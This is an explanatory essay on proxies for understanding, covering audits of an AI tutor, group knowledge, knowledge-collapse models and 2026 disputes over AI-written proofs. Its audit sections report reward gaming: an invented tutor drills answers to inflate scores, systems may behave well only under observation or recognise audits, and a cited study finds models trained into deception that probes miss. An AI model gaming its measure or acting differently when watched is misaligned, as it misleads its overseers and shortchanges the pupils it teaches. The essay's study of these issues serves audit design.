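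Using a score doesn't have to lead to this. Nguyen excludes cases where people choose a proxy, monitor it and adapt it to fit what they really value. A developer can make that monitoring and adapting easier by writing down, before she sees any results, what pupils should be able to do and what evidence would lead her to abandon the score.

### The auditor's checks

No single check covers all four routes, so an auditor should combine several.

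- *Hidden examiners.* The tutor and its developer don't know who the examiners are, which pupils they will test or when. This makes it harder to tailor lessons to an examiner's taste or behave well only under observation.
- *Novel questions.* People with no access to the training questions write new ones from the agreed scope. Some change only the numbers or wording of an old question, to detect drilling, and others test transfer.
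- *Delayed tests without AI.* These work as they do in trials of learning. The auditor counts the people who dropped out as well as those who return.
- *Arguing the opposing case.* The person gives the best case for a view she rejects, then says what evidence would decide between the two. Somebody who has only absorbed a list of claims for one side will struggle.
- *Comparing confidence with accuracy.* The person says how likely each answer is to be right. If confidence rises and accuracy doesn't, the lesson has made her more certain without making her better informed.

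The last two checks can also be gamed. A fluent person may recite someone else's case for the opposing view, so the examiner needs to ask follow-up questions. A tutor could close the gap between confidence and accuracy by making pupils less confident, so the auditor has to report accuracy alongside the gap.

Announcing the opposing-case check in advance may change how people learn. According to Scientific American, people feel less need to reach a quick conclusion if they know they will have to defend their judgement later. That could help in a lesson, but an auditor who wants to know what a tutor normally achieves should not announce the check.

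Looking inside the system is not yet a dependable substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small program that checks a model's internal state for signs of bad behaviour. The same type of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on models whose training had accidentally taught them to mislead.

### An invented audit

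A hypothetical company trains an AI tutor to teach electric circuits. The reward is pupils' average score on a bank of 2,000 questions straight after the lesson. The company saves three versions of the tutor and hires an auditor, who randomly assigns 200 pupils to each. Teachers unknown to the company write new questions, which the pupils answer on paper two weeks after the lesson. All the figures are made up.

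| Measure | Before training | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained score, on the question bank | 52% | 68% | 84% |
| Held-out score, on new questions two weeks later | 45% | 52% | 46% |
| Average confidence on the new questions | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| Average mark for arguing the opposing case | 40% | 45% | 33% |
| Pupils who finished the course and both tests | 96% | 95% | 95% |

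The trained score rises by 32 points over all of training, and the held-out score by 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 4 points between two versions. The held-out score's gain in the first half of training and its loss in the second are therefore probably both real.

The auditor next looks for how the tutor raised the score. Almost all the pupils finished, so the tutor did not raise it by driving pupils away. The company drew questions from the bank at random throughout, which rules out a change in the question set. A computer marked the answers against a key, so pupils could not have gained marks by impressing a judge.

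The remaining possibility is that the lessons give away the answers. The auditor reads them and finds that the final version rehearses 80% of the question bank almost word for word. Its pupils score 92% on those questions and 52% on the rest, which is no better than the average before training. When she changes the number of batteries in a rehearsed question, the score falls to 55%.

The other measures show what drilling did to the pupils. They were overconfident by 5 points with the first two versions and by 28 points with the final version, perhaps because the questions felt familiar. For the opposing case, the examiner asked why someone might think that a bulb uses up electric current, and what measurement would prove them wrong. Pupils of the final version mostly repeated that current is the same all round a simple loop, and few suggested measuring it on both sides of the bulb.

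The auditor advises the company not to release the final version. The halfway version looks better, but she picked it for its high score, so she tests it again on new pupils with new questions before recommending it.

### When the audit becomes a target

The company might respond by adding the auditor's questions to the reward. Training would then push the tutor to drill those too, and the auditor would need different questions for the next audit. A critic could conclude that every check stops working once something depends on its result, so auditing only postpones the problem.

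Some measures stay much more reliable than others when a model is optimised against them. Wen and colleagues found that a model wrote more deceptive programs when rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, but improved when rewarded for true correctness. Nobody has a test of understanding as complete as their test of correctness, but new questions from a wide scope are harder to drill for than a fixed bank of 2,000.

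The company can also keep the audit out of training altogether. Even then, information leaks through its decisions. If a bad tutor has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company keeps submitting new versions until one passes, its chance of success within 20 independent attempts is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%.$$

Choosing between versions causes a milder form of the same problem. In the invented audit, each version's average held-out score has a random error of about 1.4 points. If all three versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would seem about 1.2 points better than it was. With 1,000 versions, it would seem about 4.6 points better. A company that uses an audit twice a year therefore distorts it much less than one that uses it after every training run. The auditor should record every attempt, including failures, and replace her questions after each attempt.

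Fresh questions are a weaker defence against a system that can recognise an audit. Hidden examiners help, but hiding them gets harder as systems get better at noticing small differences between a test and ordinary use. An auditor can instead sample lessons from ordinary use and invite those pupils to a test afterwards, so that nothing distinguishes an audited lesson while it is happening. She needs the pupils' consent beforehand, and has to ask everyone so that the request doesn't reveal who will be tested.

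Manheim (2020) accepts in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people use metrics to steer a system. An audit can still show how large the distortion has become. To do this, the auditor needs the authority to reject a tutor even while the score it is trained on is still rising, and an income that doesn't depend on the verdict.

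## Specifying knowledge that a group shares

When the recipient is a community, grading people one at a time doesn't show what the community knows. The designer first has to decide what it means for a group to know a fact. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives several definitions for networks of computers, which work equally well for people.

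### Four meanings of "the group knows"

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, writes $K_i\varphi$ for "person $i$ knows that $\varphi$ is true". She knows it if $\varphi$ is true in every situation that her information leaves open. For a group $G$, there are four candidates:

- *Distributed knowledge*, $D_G\varphi$. Somebody who knew everything that each member knows would know $\varphi$.
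- *Someone knows*, $S_G\varphi$. At least one member knows $\varphi$.
- *Everyone knows*, $E_G\varphi$. Each member knows $\varphi$. $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and $E_G^k\varphi$ repeats "everyone knows that" $k$ times.
- *Common knowledge*, $C_G\varphi$. $E_G^k\varphi$ holds for every $k$, without end.

Each state implies the ones listed before it but not the ones listed after it. Suppose Mia, Noor and Omar are planning a walk across a tidal bay, and $\varphi$ is "the water will cut the walkers off".

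| What happens | Strongest state reached | What the group still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mia knows that the channel fills two hours before high water, Noor that high water is at six, and Omar that the walkers will reach the channel at half past four | Distributed knowledge | Nobody has all three facts, so nobody knows $\varphi$ |
| Noor and Omar each tell Mia what they know | Someone knows | Noor and Omar haven't heard the conclusion |
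| Mia sends each of them a private message, and both read it | Everyone knows | Noor can't tell whether Omar knows |
| The three meet and Mia says it aloud | Common knowledge | Nothing, if they all take it for granted that everyone heard and understood |

Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about muddy children to show what the last step adds when all three already know. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then keeps asking whether either of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and both say yes the second time.

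The father told the children only what each could already see. But before he spoke, Alice couldn't rule out that she was clean and that Bob saw no mud, so Bob's first "no" would have told her nothing. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped. Similarly, an AI system that gives thousands of users the same fact in separate conversations can make sure that they all know it, but not that any of them knows the others do.

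### The coordinated attack

Common knowledge matters when people have to act together. A driver crosses on green because she expects the drivers on the other road to know what red means, and to know that she is relying on them to stop.

The coordinated attack problem shows how hard this state is to reach. Two generals camp on opposite hills. They will win if they attack at the same time, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

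General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends a reply. B doesn't know whether the reply arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on. No number of confirmations is enough, even if every messenger gets through. Suppose some plan worked after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, so B would have to join an attack he was never told about. Therefore, no such plan exists.

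Halpern and Moses explain the result with two theorems. The first is that under any correct plan, whenever the generals attack, they have common knowledge that they are attacking. The second is that messages sent over a channel that can lose them never create common knowledge that wouldn't have arisen without them; each delivered message adds only one more "knows that".

Even a reliable channel may not be enough to create common knowledge. If a message arrives either at once or after $\epsilon$ seconds, and nobody can tell which, each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another $\epsilon$ seconds, and the series never ends. A fixed delay would solve this, as would a shared clock if the message states when it was sent. Strictly speaking, people at a meeting can't reach common knowledge of anything new, because they can't be sure they all took it in at the same instant. Halpern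 and Moses argue that people can still safely act as if they had common knowledge when nothing they will ever observe could contradict it.

Most tasks also need less than perfect simultaneity, so a designer can set a weaker target.

| Target | What it requires | What the channel has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| $E^k$ for a chosen $k$ | Everyone knows that everyone knows, to a fixed depth | Enough successful messages to reach that depth |
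| ε-common knowledge | Everyone learns the fact within $\epsilon$ seconds of one another, and knows that this is so | Delivery to everyone within a window of known length |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Everyone knows the fact at a set time on their own clock, and knows that the others do | Limits on delays and on how far clocks can differ |
| Eventual common knowledge | Everyone learns the fact sooner or later, and knows that the others will | Guaranteed delivery, however late |
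| Coordination with high probability | If one person acts, the others very probably do too | A known chance of losing a message |

With two muddy children, $E^2$ is enough, and with ten it takes $E^{10}$. For the generals, no $E^k$ is enough, and they can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. They can still make failure unlikely. Suppose A commits to attacking and sends three messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, and B attacks if any of them arrives. A then attacks alone only one time in 1,000.

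A designer of a flood-warning system could set a target like this for the wardens who have to close a crossing together. To test whether they meet it, she could ask each warden whether the crossing is safe, and then what the other wardens would say and do. Questions with more than two or three levels of "knows that" are hard to follow, so a surprise drill would be a better test of whether the wardens coordinate.

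### When a group understands

Under these definitions, people know everything that follows from their information, whether or not they have worked it out. Three engineers could therefore have distributed knowledge of why a bridge is failing even if no discussion between them would ever produce the explanation. Understanding also requires somebody to connect the pieces of information.

For a community to understand a subject, Heidari and Mohseni require that its claims be open to challenge and that it train successors. These conditions avoid the problems of two other accounts. One requires every member to understand the subject, so no hospital would count as understanding medicine, because some of its staff don't. The other considers only the members' combined knowledge, so it would attribute understanding to a crowd of specialists who have never met.

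Zhu and colleagues turn a similar idea into an operational definition. They treat collective understanding as a capacity that a group has when its members understand complementary parts of a subject, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can renew all this when the evidence or the membership changes. The definition doesn't assume that an organisation has a mind of its own, and it doesn't require any member to understand everything or all members to agree. A database that contains the answer is only a resource until people can connect it with what they know.

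The definition is useful because each part suggests a test. The tests below are for an imaginary team that runs a tide-warning service.

| Part | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary grasp | Question each member alone about every part of the service | Nobody can explain one part, or only one person can |
| Finding expertise | Describe a strange fault and ask a random member whom to call | She calls the wrong person, or doesn't know that a specialist exists |
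| Combining expertise | Set a problem that needs a tide specialist, a programmer and someone who knows the rules for closing the crossing | Each gives a correct account of their own part, but the team has no answer |
| Examining disagreement | Give two members evidence that points in different directions | They split the difference or defer to the senior person without comparing the evidence |
| Renewal | Replace some members, change a fact about the channel and repeat the other tests | The new team follows the old instructions |

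Suppose the team answers 40 questions, first separately and then together. Separately, 8 questions are answered correctly by all three members, and 30 by at least one. Together, the team answers 34 correctly. If 6 of these are questions that nobody could answer alone, the team must have missed 2 that at least one member had answered correctly. The 6 new correct answers show that the members can combine what they know. The 2 missed questions are worth investigating, because the team may have ignored a member who knew the answer.

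Zhu and colleagues propose a similar check for handovers between teams. Before anyone relies on the handover, the new team has to find, combine and apply the relevant expertise, explain the limits of its knowledge and identify open questions. Existing products do less. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, can pass a conversation and its history from an AI agent to a human representative, but its documentation doesn't describe testing whether the representative understands the conversation.

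Passing the check doesn't prove that the group understands everything it needs to, and detailed records of who knows what can become intrusive. The group also depends on its specialists being available. Zhu and colleagues suggest having more than one member learn critical knowledge, which takes more resources but protects the group when someone leaves.

### Why agreement is a poor proxy

Agreement is much easier to measure than shared knowledge. It is the right measure for a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, because any choice works if everyone makes the same one. But on questions of fact, a system can produce agreement by spreading an error or by silencing people who disagree.

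Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 are right. A designer measures agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen answers match.

| What the system does | Agreement among those who answer | Share of all 100 who are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 60% |
| Persuades everyone of the wrong answer | 100% | 0% |
| Discourages the 40 who are wrong from answering | 100% | 60% |
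| Explains the evidence, so that 30 of those 40 change their minds | 82% | 90% |

A reward for agreement would rank the only useful intervention below both harmful ones. In the third row, the system silenced people who happened to be wrong, but it would have scored just as high if it had silenced the 60 who were right.

Agreement can make a group less accurate even when the shared source is good. Suppose five advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right about 84% of the time. If all five instead copy one AI system that is right 80% of the time, each adviser improves and they always agree, but the vote is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

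In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues use a mathematical model to study AI systems that pool what people believe. In their model, replacing several specialised local systems with one global system makes people learn less well about at least one of the things they want to know. If the system is updated too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of conditions.

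An evaluator may not notice that several sources share an origin. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person may write an article herself but take its substance from a chatbot, and a detector of AI-written text won't flag it. Ten such articles look like ten independent sources. The same happens without AI when writers all rely on the top search results, but AI makes derivative articles much easier to produce.

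Zhu and colleagues warn that a shared explanation can help an organisation coordinate while suppressing disagreements that matter to public debate. They propose keeping a record of disagreements and asking for independent accounts where a claim needs adversarial scrutiny. An evaluator should also collect answers privately before any discussion, count the people who don't answer, and compare the answers with the truth where it is known. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, the evaluator should find out who changed their minds and why.

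### Knowledge collapse

Each of the five advisers had a good reason to copy the AI system. Two models of *knowledge collapse* describe what happens when a whole society repeatedly chooses whether to do the same.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) is about rare knowledge. Its model represents the truth as a bell curve, with widely held ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, or less for an AI-generated sample that comes only from the middle. They choose whichever benefits them more, but their sample also adds to public knowledge, which Peterson estimates from the 100 most recent samples.

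As more people take the discount, public beliefs lose their tails. Peterson reports that in the default version, a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. The loss grows over time only if new generations replace old ones and inherit the narrower beliefs. Without that turnover, Peterson finds that society loses at most the tails that the AI cuts off, and public beliefs then stay stable.

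The model assumes that AI output leaves out the tails, so it can't show that real systems do. Peterson also outlines a way to measure how varied different models' answers are. In his simulations, the harm is smaller when people know that rare knowledge may be valuable, because some of them will then pay for it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that if a few language models distribute most knowledge, the companies that own them gain political influence over which subjects the public considers important.

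In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the AI gives accurate advice and the damage comes from people making less effort to learn. The model rests on five assumptions:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. The second is useless without the first.
2. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also produce a little general knowledge that others can use.
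3. Nobody is rewarded for that contribution, so people consider only their own case when deciding how hard to work.
4. AI gives advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge.
5. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

Let $X_t$ be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the public record describes the current state of the world. If one generation's effort adds $a_t$, the next generation inherits $X_{t+1}$, where

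$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+a_t}+\Sigma^2$$

and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes. For example, if $\Sigma^2=0.05$, a stock of 4 stays at 4 as long as each generation adds 1. If AI advice makes people work half as hard, so that each generation adds only 0.5, the stock falls towards 2.9. It then falls further, because effort pays less when there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

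Whether this spiral ends at zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, or how strongly people respond to a change in what effort earns them. The critical value is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 4%. When a stock close to zero shrinks to a tenth of its size, maintaining it takes only about a hundredth of the previous effort. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to a tenth, which is more than enough for the stock to recover, but with an elasticity of 6, effort falls to a thousandth and the stock disappears.

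Below the critical value, more accurate AI lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge but doesn't create a trap. Above it, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and once AI is accurate enough, every society loses it all. Under a further technical condition, long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of AI accuracy and declines beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a regulator could respond by first suppressing AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then permanently limiting the accuracy of the advice. This works only if the remaining stock is large enough to recover once people stop using the advice.

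They describe the analysis as "purely theoretical", but cite signs that the mechanism is real. Activity fell on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as people turned to AI for the same help. People also read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This is evidence that people contribute less to the public record, but not that society as a whole knows less.

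*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises five objections to the model: it draws a fixed line between general and particular knowledge, it assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge, it depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured, it follows a long history of similar alarms, and its proposed remedy is politically infeasible. The unmeasured elasticity is the most damaging to any forecast, because its value determines whether the trap exists. The history of alarms is weaker evidence, since earlier tools didn't advise people on their particular cases.

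Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the second objection with a version in which AI also produces general knowledge, as it can in mathematics, where software can check proofs. The stock then never reaches zero, but if the AI's contribution stays the same, more accurate advice still reduces both human effort and the stock. The objection is also incomplete for a designer whose objective is human understanding, because $X_t$ measures the precision of the public record, and AI discoveries could keep it high while hardly anyone understood them.

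In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlapping generations. Adding older people who pass on what they know, or people with different preferences, would change the results about stability. This is plausible, because a few people who learn for pleasure would keep working when the reward fell. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that institutions can make effort less elastic, for example by requiring years of medical training.

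In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely, whereas limiting AI accuracy deprives people of good advice today. The model's critics also favour better sharing. A designer could have an assistant offer to publish a solution that a user has tested, along with the user's explanation of why it worked. The explanation should be the user's own, since a reworded chatbot answer would lengthen the public record without adding knowledge to it.

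## Mathematics in 2026: solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Mathematicians have long treated a solved problem as a sign that somebody has understood something new. In 2026, AI systems began solving famous problems faster than anyone could explain the solutions, and mathematicians started to argue publicly about what a proof is for.

The first joint statement, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), came on 2 June. A working group of 16 people wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The *Leiden Declaration* says that a proof makes its conclusion as certain as possible and shows why it is true. It warns that AI systems produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, and that companies may steer research towards questions that are easy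 to automate.

The group also explains that AI companies are drawn to mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. A developer can therefore generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results to train a model. These checks establish that a proof is correct, but not whether it explains why the result is true.

### Tao's five goals

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lectured on this problem in July and published the lecture in August as *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He assumes AI systems will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from research. Using problem-solving as his example, he states a goal, looks for a way to meet it that would disappoint mathematicians, and adds a condition to rule it out.

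1. *Solve as many unsolved problems as possible.* This goal encourages wrong answers. Mathematicians with public email addresses already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers.
2. *Verify the solutions.* People can catch wrong answers, as can programs such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. But a system may then produce a long, correct proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it. The Erdős problems database, an online collection, already contains dozens of AI-generated submissions. In many cases no expert has offered to vouch for the proof, and some submitters admit they aren't qualified to.
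3. *Communicate them clearly.* AI write-ups have almost perfect grammar, but they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new idea. Even a readable proof contributes little if other mathematicians don't use its ideas.
4. *Have the community digest and accept them.* Referees examine the work and other mathematicians build on it. If too many proofs reach this stage, nobody has time to connect them.
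5. *Absorb them into the standard theory.* Mathematicians find the most natural version of a result, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and teach it to students. Tao considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable. AI developers depend on it too, because their systems learned from the theories it produced.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, who works on the mathematics of black holes, gives an example of the last stage. Niels Abel proved that no general formula built from roots can solve equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois later explained which equations such formulas can solve, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. A count of solved problems would include Abel's result but might leave out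 Galois's.

### Why the goals came apart

Tao lists goals besides solving problems, including developing theories, training students, sustaining a community and creating beautiful work. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Somebody who spent years on a hard problem might invent a technique, other researchers would form a community around it, and one of them would write a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore judge a field by the problems it solved and leave the other goals unstated.

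Solved problems worked as a proxy for understanding because a person usually had to understand something new to solve a famous problem. An AI system can now solve one without anybody gaining that understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, compares this to being airdropped onto the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

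The number of solved problems can grow much faster than the number of solutions mathematicians absorb. Suppose the mathematicians in a field solve four problems a year and have time to absorb five solutions. The number of solutions is then a good guide to how much they absorb. If AI raises that number to 50, it has grown more than twelvefold, but the mathematicians can absorb only one more solution than before. They may absorb fewer if the people who used to write textbooks now spend their time checking proofs.

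Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to trigger Goodhart's law here. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it good at doing well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. AI companies also have a financial incentive to produce results that they can quote and rank. The first reason applies less to formal proofs, because Lean rejects a flawed step however convincing it looks, but the second still applies, because a company can advertise a verified proof that nobody has explained.

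Counting solutions can also miss understanding that people gain from failed attempts. Timothy Gowers, another leading mathematician, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) how he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Repeating this gave 12, 18 and 24, and then 6 each time. He found that taking differences *n* times in a list of *n*th powers always gives the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. He never proved the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he met them later.

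### When polish hides the difficulty

A designer might respond by rewarding AI systems for clear exposition. Tao argues that this can also go too far, because a very polished proof may make difficult steps look as easy as routine ones.

When people write up a proof, the parts they found hard usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. Tao calls these traces "natural friction" and says they show readers where to slow down. He distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typing errors, which doesn't help readers. An AI system may remove both kinds and leave a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao includes a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated in frustration when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

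This is one exceptional reader's experience, and other readers may have given up on Bourgain. Experiments on learning offer some support, since practice that causes more errors often produces more lasting learning, but these experiments mostly used much simpler tasks. A direct trial would give mathematicians either a polished or an unpolished version of the same proof and later ask them to prove a related result.

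If a developer rewards a system for readers' clarity ratings, training could remove difficulty that is useful to readers. Rewarding the system for sounding hesitant would be no better, because it could add apologetic remarks at random. The developer could instead ask readers to identify the hardest step and say why it is hard, then compare their answers with those of experts who know the proof well.

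In 1994, the mathematician William Thurston proposed judging mathematicians' success instead by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He denied that they were trying to meet a production quota. By his standard, Gowers's failed attempt on Fermat was a small success, and a correct proof that nobody reads achieves nothing. An AI explanation that helped people think more clearly would count in full. To apply the standard, an evaluator has to examine people rather than proofs.

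### First Proof

First Proof provides some of the best controlled evidence on whether AI systems can produce correct and readable mathematics. Mathematicians contribute research-level problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems in the first batch, and said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

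Tao describes the second batch, which tested four AI systems using models that were publicly available by 28 May. Experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Here, a problem counts as solved if any of the four systems passed. If every system had the same independent chance of passing each problem, a chance of about 26% would be enough to expect seven of the ten problems to be solved. Or one system could have passed all seven. In either case, a mathematician using the systems would have to recognise which solutions were good. The referees' grades are evidence that experts find a paper acceptable, which is weaker than evidence that its readers learned something.

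### The September declaration

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize. The problem asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down after starting from a smooth flow. An unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof that they can. According to Hindustan Times, the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

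Shortly before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted proofs on related problems. Mint reports that Buckmaster apologised for the presentation and described one of the papers as "AI slop". He had wanted to spend weeks making the machine-generated proofs readable, but said outside pressure had prevented it.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories include Tao, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Pierre Deligne. They argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They add that AI-generated ideas will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and pass them on.

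More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some prominent mathematicians declined. Gowers agreed with much of it but objected to its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both groups, and he doesn't want to tell a large group of colleagues that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, solved problems are a proxy for understanding for some mathematicians and part of the objective for others, so a designer has to ask which goal her users have.

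Two further replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have always rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to reward this for decades and then blame machines for becoming very good at it. Tao would also change what the profession rewards, giving less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for exposition and refereeing.

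Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. This is a fair objection to requiring every user to understand every proof. But a mathematician who uses a theorem can usually find a specialist who understands the proof, or several who understand it between them, whereas some AI-generated proofs may have no such specialists.

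### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They covered 372 families of results, some with several proofs of the same claim. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

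If an expert needed two weeks to check and understand each family, one person working every week of the year would need more than 14 years for all 372. Many experts could share the work, but each family needs somebody who knows its field, and those people have other work. Klainerman calls the release "hostile" because it left mathematicians to check the proofs, find the main ideas and work out what they imply.

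OpenAI supplied more information than it had in September. Tao had complained that companies announce their successes and not their failures, and the figure of 4,000 gives readers some idea of how often the model failed. The release also included abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families, fewer than 3% of the total. These summaries may record some of the false starts that a polished paper leaves out. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company didn't publish its prompts.

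Corrections began almost immediately. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after someone found a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. The number of corrections doesn't measure the error rate, because some errors may remain undetected. The corrections do show that people were reading at least some of the papers and that OpenAI was willing to fix them.

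### A certificate for a different proof

A Lean check may apply to a different argument from the one people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty proof that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0\quad\text{whenever }x\ge-1.$$

The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. Astra used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The claim was therefore true and verified, although the written proof was wrong.

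Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires five. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a quantity involving pressure, by different arguments, and neither bound can easily replace the other.

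They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has passed a demanding check, but a student who works through the paper may be learning an argument that no computer has verified.

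Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular paper. When they asked Astra to look for discrepancies in the lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. A publisher could require authors to link every lemma to its Lean version and have a mathematician compare the two. The comparison would take longer than running Lean, but less time than refereeing the whole proof.

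### What followed

Other mathematicians began formalising OpenAI's results themselves. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) cites several of these projects, including one from October by Ruiz Chen and contributors to AxiomMath on a result in quantum physics. Its references also show why the label "formalised" needs care. The OpenAI Lean code listed for a family of results about recovering geometry from measurements on part of a boundary concerns a different kind of claim, that measurements can fail to determine an object's conductivity.

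On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the model's output for two of them. One proves the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. On 3 November, a group called formalize.now published a Lean-checked disproof of a version of that hypothesis.

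The third announcement concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another Clay prize problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. This reduces the risk of publishing a mistake, but other mathematicians cannot check the proof or learn from it until it is released.

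When mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many criticised AI companies for publishing nearly impenetrable papers and keeping details secret. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, had already said that more people without mathematical training were using AI to write papers they didn't understand, and that many of these papers were very hard to read.

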